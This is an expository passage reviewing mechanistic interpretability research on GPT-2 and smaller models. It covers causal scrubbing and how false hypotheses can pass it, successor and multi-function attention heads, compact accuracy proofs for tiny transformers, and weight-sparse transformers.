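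The researchers preferred the fifth refinement, even though the third has the highest score, 91%. The third scores well partly because it specifies little about four of the heads, while the fifth makes more claims and scores only two points lower. The first three refinements mostly give the induction heads more information, so we would expect them to raise the score. The fourth is more impressive because it removes information and still recovers 86%.

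The final version leaves about 11% of the loss unexplained. Its rule for exceptions is known to be crude, because it treats "to" and "a" the same way even though they affect the previous-token head differently. The score also falls when the test includes all tokens instead of only those on the list.

More importantly, the hypotheses specify which information reaches the induction heads but not what the heads do with it. The researchers had two ideas about why three tokens matter. The heads might respond more strongly to longer matches, or they might use the context to decide which tokens are worth copying. The second refinement allows both, so its 76% result isn't evidence for one over the other.

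### Is the test too strict?

Neel Nanda worried in a comment on the main post that causal scrubbing is too strict a standard for a legitimate circuit. One of the Redwood researchers later replied that if the model has the structure a hypothesis describes, the permitted swaps shouldn't hurt its performance. Both have a point, because the 35% score refutes the simple account as a full description of what these heads read but doesn't show that the heads aren't doing induction. Specialists don't seem to have believed the simple account was complete either. When Redwood asked some researchers from an earlier study of induction heads to guess the score, their answers were roughly right.

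A middling score is harder to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood authors, admitted he was confused about what the numbers meant, and suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. He later said the post's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work. He thinks other researchers rarely adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

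### How a false hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial computations whose workings are known exactly. In one, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The computation gets every sum wrong by adding an extra 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number, which lets the experimenter swap that number at random:

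| Real last number | Swapped-in number | Error before the swap | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though half of the answers changed. Changes are more likely to cancel out like this when a model performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some answers. Looking at each example separately would expose the problem, and the Redwood researchers had begun to do this.

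They had reasons for using the average. If a model's outputs contain random noise, a test that compares every output penalises an explanation for not predicting the noise, even when the noise has nothing to do with why the model performs well. Comparing outputs also can't detect every omission. An author's reply beneath the appendix gives the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis that mentions only the first term predicts every output but leaves out the other two terms. Similarly, an explanation that ignores negative heads such as L10H7 may overestimate how much a copying mechanism contributes.

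A false hypothesis can even make the model look better than it is. The appendix describes a game with easy and hard rounds, in which the model is asked to guess a bit it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The model therefore guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points per round.

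Suppose a researcher claims that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. If the right answer is 1, the experimenter may swap in any round where the hypothesis says the model answers 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess 1, so the scrubbed model gives the right answer in half of the hard rounds and declines in the rest. Its average rises to about 2.6 points because the experimenter used the right answers to choose the swaps.

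A more ordinary problem is that a hypothesis can be vague. If the hypothesis is that one part of a network sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting algorithm that part uses. A Redwood researcher replied that this is true only when sorting is a single step in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis included the steps of one algorithm and the model used another, the swaps could reveal the mistake.

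The score also depends on which loss is scored as 0%. For the parenthesis checker, Redwood Research used the loss when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs, and its full hypothesis recovered 72%. The intact model's loss was only 0.0003, so it was nearly always right and extremely confident. If it were equally confident on every input, and half of the inputs were balanced, shuffling would raise the loss to about 4.1. A model that ignored the parentheses and assigned 50% to each answer would have a loss of 0.69 and score 83%. Redwood chose shuffling because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, but the 72% is clearly not comparable with the 89% for induction heads.

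The test also can't show which of two features the model detects if they always occur together in the dataset. Some swaps are impossible because no other text has the required property. To make it harder for a wrong hypothesis to pass, the appendix proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much. This would expose the smuggled answers and the omitted negative heads, but the researchers couldn't find a general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the same computation into different steps.

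### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. Some of these explanations were incompatible, because they attributed different algorithms to the network or placed the same algorithm in different parts of it. These results come from tiny networks and toy tasks, so they don't tell us how common the problem is in language models.

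*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same criticism of interchange intervention accuracy, a close relative of the causal scrubbing score. To calculate it, an experimenter swaps activations in the network, makes the corresponding swaps in the proposed algorithm and counts how often the two outputs agree. Incompatible explanations can get equally high scores. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that a test can't distinguish, instead of just one.

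For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness to mean that two different circuits both preserve performance within a set tolerance. It measures their similarity by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 20 in common, would score 20/180, or 0.11. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues have found circuits for the same task that are sparse and faithful but differ in structure. That paper's own experiments show that the choice of ablation can matter just as much, since zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

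Removing parts one at a time is not enough to show that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three parts, where removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together leaves the first, which works by itself.

One reason different circuits can pass is that the model may have several routes to the same answer, as GPT-2 Small does with its backup heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models can run more than one algorithm for a task, and that differently worded IOI prompts lead to different circuits. In such cases, two circuits can both be correct but incomplete.

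Alternatively, the test may not distinguish between two explanations of the same parts, such as the two ideas about why induction heads use the last three tokens. More swaps of the same kind wouldn't help, but an experimenter could vary the length of the match while keeping the token to be copied the same. The heads' attention should increase with the length if they respond to longer matches, and stay about the same if they only select tokens worth copying.

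## Successor heads: one head with several functions

Redwood Research tested its induction heads mainly at positions where repetition tends to help, so the scores don't show what else those heads do. Gould and colleagues asked what else successor heads do. These heads raise the logit of the next item in an ordered series, so one that attends to "Monday" promotes "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. When they examined one of these heads on ordinary text, they found that most of its benefit came from places where the next word didn't continue a series.

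### Succession in the weights

Gould and colleagues searched for successor heads with the same calculation as the OV test of L10H7, which gives the change in every token's logit when a head attends to a single source token. They applied it to eight series: numbers up to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", the letters of the alphabet, and the full and short names of days and months. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a head that scores above one half is a successor head. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head. In GPT-2 Large, no head scored above one half.

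The head itself seems to make the step from one item to the next. Gould and colleagues tried to read the successor directly from the first MLP layer's output, using a version of the logit lens with a fitted correction, and succeeded less than 1% of the time. They mostly found common word pairs, such as "first time" and "Sunday morning".

They also found part of the input representation that the head uses. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the first MLP layer's output for number tokens into features, which are learned directions, and found some that correspond to the last digit. One of them is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second" and "February". If the head uses these features, swapping them should change its output. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Such swaps worked in 89%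 of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, when the new digit was larger than the old one. Swaps to a smaller digit often failed, and swaps didn't work for days or letters.

Attention patterns are a less reliable way to find these heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models of about a billion parameters for heads that attend to the current item, as successor heads typically do. The best candidates in two models put at least 78% of their attention on that item. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 7% on the current item and 91% on the token before it, although the model completed series about as well as the others. The paper concludes that Pythia's mechanism is structured differently. But the screen didn't check what the head writes, so it may have picked the wrong head.

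The weights test is also narrow. "Tuesday" has to outrank only the six other days, and the series cover about a thousand of some 50,000 tokens. A head could pass and still do something unrelated whenever it attends to a token outside the series.

### What the percentages are percentages of

To see what L12H0 does in practice, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile and ablated the head's direct effect at every position. They kept the positions where this raised the loss and sorted them by four tests:

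| Behaviour | The correct next token is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successorship | the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most | "15" after "14- and" |
| Acronym | an acronym whose last letter begins the most attended token | "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense" |
| Greater-than | later in a series than one of the five, but not a successor | "third" when the head attends to "first" |
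| Copying | one of the five, repeated | a name from earlier in the text |

Each behaviour's share is then

share = (rise in loss at positions that pass the test) / (rise in loss at all positions where ablation raises it)

Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.6 in a numbered list, by 0.2 before an acronym and by 0.2 at an unclassified position, and lowers it by 0.5 at a fourth position. Successorship then accounts for 60% of the total increase, which leaves out the fourth position because the loss fell there.

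The shares depend on the route and the replacement value. The last column is what remains after subtracting the four published figures from 100%.

| Effect and ablation | Successorship | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% | 46% |
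| Total, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% | 46% |

With mean ablation of the direct effect, successorship rises to 38.2% and the unclassified share falls to 28.7%.

The 33% means that a third of the head's reduction in loss through its direct path, counting only positions where it helps, comes from positions where the right answer happened to be a successor. It doesn't mean that a third of the head's output is succession, or that succession occurs at a third of positions. The 76.9% for L10H7 is a different kind of number, because McDougall and colleagues kept only the proposed mechanism and measured how well this preserved the model's predictions. Gould and colleagues sorted texts and didn't isolate the mechanism. Their tests also leave out the head's mistakes. If the head promotes "Tuesday" and the text continues with something else, the harm appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

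Gould and colleagues take the low indirect share as some evidence that later components matter little for succession, but 6.5% of a large indirect benefit could exceed 33% of a small direct one. The total share under mean ablation is better evidence that the direct path dominates, because at 27% it is closer to the direct share than to the indirect one.

### Why the name fits a minority of the effect

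Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts with numbered lists or citations, such as a text that ends in "[^" and should continue with "3". On all 64, L12H0 made a larger direct contribution to the right answer than any other head. They conclude that the head is necessary for numbered listing. This slightly overstates the result, because other components may take over if the head is removed, but the head clearly matters a great deal for this task.

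This is compatible with the 33%, because nearly every numbered list may rely on L12H0 even though numbered lists are a small part of the text where L12H0 is useful. A researcher who starts from a task sees that the task needs the head, but not what else the head does.

Researchers also tend to name a head for what distinguishes it from other heads. When Gould and colleagues looked only at positions where L12H0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head, successorship was again the most common behaviour and copying almost disappeared. L12H0 does some copying, but other heads nearly always do more of it, so copying is an unlikely basis for its name.

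### Listing a head's functions

Kissane and colleagues started from the heads instead of a task. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, using the outputs of all twelve heads joined end to end. Every feature is therefore a list of 768 numbers, 64 for each head, and the length of a head's slice shows roughly how much that head contributes:

head's share of a feature = (length of its slice) / (sum of the lengths of all twelve slices)

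For each of the 144 heads, they read through the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether these belonged together.

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| All but one or two related | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 |

Their estimate that about 90% of heads have several functions counts only the first row as single-purpose. The figure drops to 85% if heads with one or two stray features also count as single-purpose.

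One check, on head L10H2, did not use the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. On artificial texts for each task, ablating L10H2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The method also distinguished between two induction heads, L5H1 and L5H5. The features of L5H1 respond mostly to repetitions of two or more tokens. When Kissane and colleagues shortened such repetitions to a single token, L5H1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. So attention depends on the length of the match, at least for L5H1. This was one of the two explanations that causal scrubbing couldn't tell apart in Redwood's smaller model.

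Ten features is a small sample. Unrelated features are reasonable evidence that a head has several functions, but ten related ones are weak evidence that it has only one, because features with other functions may rank lower. The number of functions also depends on how broadly the annotator groups the features. For example, all ten features of L5H10 promote words that suit the current topic. The annotator counted the head as having several functions because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues accept that it could equally be a single "context" head.

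### Functions spread across heads

The autoencoder also found features that several heads produce together. In a small two-layer model, one feature is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and makes the model more likely to predict a question mark. Three heads each account for more than a tenth of the feature's variation.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, with about 6,000 small units instead of 12 heads. At any position, 64 units are active, and each writes only along its own output direction. About a quarter of the units drew on several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase such as "thank you", drew almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7.

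However, both of those heads are induction heads, so they may just be doing the same job. In a stronger version of the idea, called attention superposition, a function would be hard to see in any one head and would appear only in several together. In *HeadVis*, a study of heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

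In a related experiment from *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), Gemma-2 9B was given sums that were all one too high, such as "1+1=3", and had to continue the pattern. Ablating a group of previous-token heads almost completely restored the ordinary answers. Each head in the group conveyed different information, and some pairs had opposing effects. Together the heads promoted the correct answer plus one and, unexpectedly, the correct answer minus one. Adding one is therefore better described as a function of the group than of any single head.

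*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divided a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. The model has a typical previous-token head, L1H1, but other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. One piece of the query weights extends over several of these heads, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating the heads one at a time would have shown that several of them behave similarly, but not that their behavior has a shared cause.

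### A head that avoids its own token

Head L1H5 of GPT-2 Small shows how much one can infer from attention patterns. On several hundred sequences, it followed three rules:

1. A token attends to others of the same kind: "cat" to "dog", "red" to "blue", "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday".
2. It doesn't attend to itself or to other copies of itself.
3. If the text contains nothing else of the same kind, it attends to the start-of-text marker.

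Mean-ablating earlier components showed that the head depends only on the token embeddings and the first MLP layer. Positional information hardly mattered, so the second rule must come from the tokens themselves. This is odd because a token is normally more similar to itself than to other tokens.

The explanation lies in the QK matrix. Let W be its symmetric part, which was enough to reproduce the pattern, and let x and y be the vectors for "cat" and "dog". If each scores the other above itself, then

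xᵀWy > xᵀWx and xᵀWy > yᵀWy

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(x − y)ᵀ W (x − y) < 0

This is possible only if W has at least one negative eigenvalue, so that similarity along some direction lowers the score. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero made tokens attend to themselves more, while related words still attended to each other, as this account predicts.

Kissane and colleagues had labelled the same head "succession or pairs related behavior" based on its features. "Monday" attending to "Tuesday" looks like succession, but "Monday" attending to "Friday" does not, and the rule about related words covers both. However, the three rules describe only where the head attends, not what it writes there. Much of the evidence also comes from shuffled lists of words from hand-picked categories, so the head may have other functions in ordinary text.

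### One broader algorithm?

As with L1H5, a head credited with four functions may have only one, which nobody has recognised yet. McDougall and colleagues, for example, replaced two labels for L10H7, anti-induction and name suppression, with a single rule. Luger and colleagues describe an induction head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. Its query and key match on the vowel sound instead of the word, but the head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports three heads whose combined output grows as a sentence approaches a requested length. Someone who tested only that task would take them for sentence-ending heads, but the paper places them in a circuit that counts down in several tasks.

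A single rule, such as "promote later items, especially the next", would cover two of L12H0's four behaviours, successorship and greater-than, whose shares of the direct effect add up to 43%. When the head attends to "third", its OV circuit favours later items in general over earlier ones, not only "fourth". Successor heads in many models, including all the Pythia models tested, also score well on Roman numerals, which weren't among the eight series.

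Acronyms are harder to include in a single rule. Gould and colleagues point out that succession and acronym completion can compete in the same place, since "the First Limited Corporation" might lead to either "Second" or "FLC". A broader rule is an improvement only if it also excludes some behaviours. The rule that the head continues whatever pattern the attended token belongs to would also cover copying, and it fits nearly every useful prediction, so those predictions can't show it to be wrong.

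Luger and colleagues studied one head of each type. The first was known for measuring line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" when "1776" is split into those two tokens, and from the end of a long word to its beginning. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The second head was known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether that is an answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The same plots for this head showed one continuous cloud.

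Because a plot of a few directions can mislead, Luger and colleagues also examined how the second head's key weights treat different inputs. The feature for "correct answer" is nearly perpendicular to other markers of relevant content in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together, so the head can't treat them very differently. For the "1776" behaviour of the first head, the nearest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the second head has one function, but they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet state the rule precisely enough to test it on every text.

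Even a precise rule may describe only part of what a head does. A third head in the study attends to the item that doesn't belong. The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

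Counting sparse units cannot settle whether succession and acronyms are separate functions. He et al. found one unit for each in Pythia-160M, which seems to suggest that they are, but also listed three units in a single layer for abbreviations in parentheses. Each unit can write in only one direction, so the method has to split any function that writes in many. Succession is such a function, because "Tuesday" and "17" need different outputs. Other decompositions also divide functions in arbitrary places. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found a component that responds mainly to "John" in a head that detects repeated names, but no counterpart for "Mary".

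Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test: split a head's weights into several smaller heads, one for each suspected function, and check that together they reproduce the original. For L12H0, an experimenter could then remove the succession part and measure the damage to acronym behaviour, then remove the acronym part and measure the damage to succession. If each removal harmed only its own behaviour, the functions would be separate for the purposes of ablation. If removing either part harmed both behaviours, the two labels would probably describe one computation.

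## Small and sparse transformers: attempts at a complete description

A complete description of successor head L12H0 would have to cover acronyms as well as succession, along with any function nobody has looked for yet. Most of the scores so far are averages over sampled text, but a complete description would have to hold on every input and include every effect, harmful or helpful, direct or indirect. The weights meet both conditions, and so does a table of the model's output for every possible input, but neither explains anything, so the description must also be shorter than the weights.

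Researchers have come closest to a complete description in networks far smaller than GPT-2 Small and in networks trained to be easy to interpret.

### How short is short enough?

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has proposed a definition of full understanding that limits the length of an explanation, measured in bits. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Each check in the explanation adds to its length. Checking a yes-or-no fact about the weights adds one bit, and confirming that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds eleven. If the true accuracy is still surprising given the estimate, that adds more bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than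 the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The amount of optimisation is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits that the weights take up.

One of the networks has ten weights and must output the position of the smaller of two numbers. The difference between its two logits follows a different linear formula in each of six regions of the input space. ARC used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits to show that the network must be right in four of the regions, and 22 bits for a near-equality in the other two. These 40 bits predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Storing the ten weights as 32-bit numbers would take 320 bits.

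Checking region by region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. It also built a 22-neuron network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but knowing that algorithm wasn't enough to explain the trained network, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own version.

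### A guaranteed accuracy for a tiny transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of a transformer into mathematical proofs about its accuracy. The model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. It reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which were right on 99.92% of lists on average.

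The QK circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. The OV circuit then raises the logit of whatever number the head attends to. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues zero-ablated the part of the attention score that depends on the source's position, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

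That ablation shows the position part is harmless on average, but a proof has to show how much harm the unexplained parts could do on any list. Gross and colleagues call their method pessimal ablation. It gives those parts the values that would damage performance most, the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation. If the model is right with the worst values, it must be right with the real ones, so the share of lists it gets right under pessimal ablation is a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy.

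The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and counts the right answers. It needs no explanation of how the model works and gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to each list would require 64 times as many runs.

Shorter proofs use the mechanism to skip cases. The head's output is a weighted average of what it would copy from each position, so a mixture of numbers can't be worse for the model than the worst number in it. To show that the model is right on 12, 31, 50, 7, we only need to check lists such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7, which contain at most three different numbers. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. "Sub-cubic" proofs are shorter still, because they group these cases and assume the worst within each group.

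| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computing operations | Numbers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The counts of operations and of numbers left open are rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column gives how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

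The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation again, but its guarantee is a further 25 points lower. The gap between that guarantee, 70.2%, and the models' actual accuracy, 99.92%, measures what the shorter proof fails to establish. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging accounts of neural networks, rates compact proofs highly because they test accuracy and simplicity together.

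The result is less impressive when judged by whether the explanation is shorter than the weights. The model's matrices contain 8,320 weights. The cubic proof leaves more numbers open than that, and even the last proof in the table leaves open about half as many numbers as there are weights. The description "attend to the largest number and copy it" omits thousands of details that a guarantee needs. Many of them concern copying, which involves a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten this part much, which they connect with not understanding how the head copies 64 different numbers through a residual stream with only 32 dimensions.

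### How small errors add up

A proof can lose much of its strength by treating related quantities as independent. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on one number in the list. When that number is small, the first term is 10 and the second is about 0. When it is large, the first is 0 and the second is about 10. The second term also varies by up to 0.5 with another number, so the true lead never falls below 9.5. But if the proof adds the separate worst cases of the two terms, 0 and −0.5, it gets a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer.

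The remedy is to average the second term for each value of the shared number and move that average into the first term before looking for the worst cases. The worst cases are then 10 and −0.5, which again gives 9.5. In the real models, this rearrangement raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Researchers can put a tight bound on the sum of many small errors only when they know how the errors are related. If 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1. If they all had the same sign, it would be 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it can rule it out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by its one dominant pattern leaves a small error. Approximating each matrix that way and assuming the errors combine in the worst way gives a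 bound orders of magnitude larger, which makes the guarantee useless.

They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, even a correct explanation of a larger network might never yield a useful guarantee. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to networks that learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face, and compares two explanations of them. Proofs based on the older explanation guaranteed nothing useful, while those based on the new one gave meaningful bounds for most of the trained models. In one example, the guarantee was 0% with the older explanation and 100% with the new one. This sharp separation makes the test valuable, but a score of 0% doesn't show that the older explanation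 is false, because a true explanation can also get 0% if it leaves out too much.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. The proof follows the error in this description through the model:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + (new error in the layer)

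K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 for every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if no layer added new error. In a story-writing model with about 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Though small, this model is far larger than the one Gross and colleagues studied, and existing crosscoders leave too much error to certify it.

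### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed how the model is trained so that there would be less to explain. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

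They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every component a gate, much as Voita and colleagues did with attention heads. But the components here are far smaller than heads. They include single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key and value vectors, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Closing a gate mean-ablates the component, with the average taken over the training data. An optimiser then looks for the gates that minimise

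task loss + k · (number of open gates)

where k sets the price of keeping a component. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training data. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Mean-ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't take over the task.

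### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark whatever the last token is.
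3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

This account, unlike that of L10H7, explains why the head attends where it does. Gao and colleagues tested the second step by fixing the query at a constant value on all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 in a zero-ablation baseline. By the formula for the fraction explained, a constant query accounts for 82% of the effect.

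Even here, the explanation covers a task, not the components that perform it. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training data.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets after a long nested list. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's low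 loss, because the prediction concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the strongest dense ones.

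Researchers are trying to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. This shows that the translated signal can control the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

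### What mean ablation leaves untested

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Redwood Research applied to induction heads. Neuron values that supposedly mean the same thing were interchangeable for only some tasks. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues also found it much harder to get good results when they set components outside the circuit to random values from the training data instead of their averages.

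They think the loss of rigour is modest. Using average values may put the model in an unnatural state, but they expect this to hurt a circuit more often than it helps, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. Mean ablation might also remove variation the model relies on, but the reverse test partly guards against this.

The first argument is weaker for circuits that an optimiser selected under mean ablation, because the optimiser can select any set of components that happens to work with those particular averages. Such a circuit could fail under random replacements. But a good circuit could also fail, because random replacements can feed it false information, as Li and Janson showed, so we can't tell from the failure alone which problem a circuit has.

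Gao and colleagues have a stronger case for preferring mean ablation to activation patching with paired prompts, a form of counterfactual ablation. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair define the variable differently but use the same name for it, so patching leaves the components that carry the name working even when they are outside the circuit. The circuit would then lack components the model needs to look up the right variable. Mean ablation removes the name, which forces the search to include those components. In early experiments, activation patching gave good scores more easily but produced less satisfactory circuits.

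### Is completeness worth aiming for?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao, argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. It also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working in future systems if we know why it works now. But it concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible.

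A commenter on the post thinks the goal is unattainable because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argues that to answer even one question with certainty, someone would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The commenter once hoped that approximate arguments would be good enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads such as L10H7. ARC avoids part of this objection because it does not require a person to keep the explanation in mind. It wants algorithms that derive estimates from a network's structure, and accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

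Others who want complete descriptions think they first need different units. Gao's post points out that every head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, whereas sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. On this view, describing a head completely is the wrong goal, because a unit of the architecture may not be a unit of the computation. Evidence that heads have several functions, and that some functions span several heads, supports this. But nobody has yet found units that clearly solve the problem. Even in the sparse models, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other work, and Gao and colleagues think sparse weights may not be enough to separate them.

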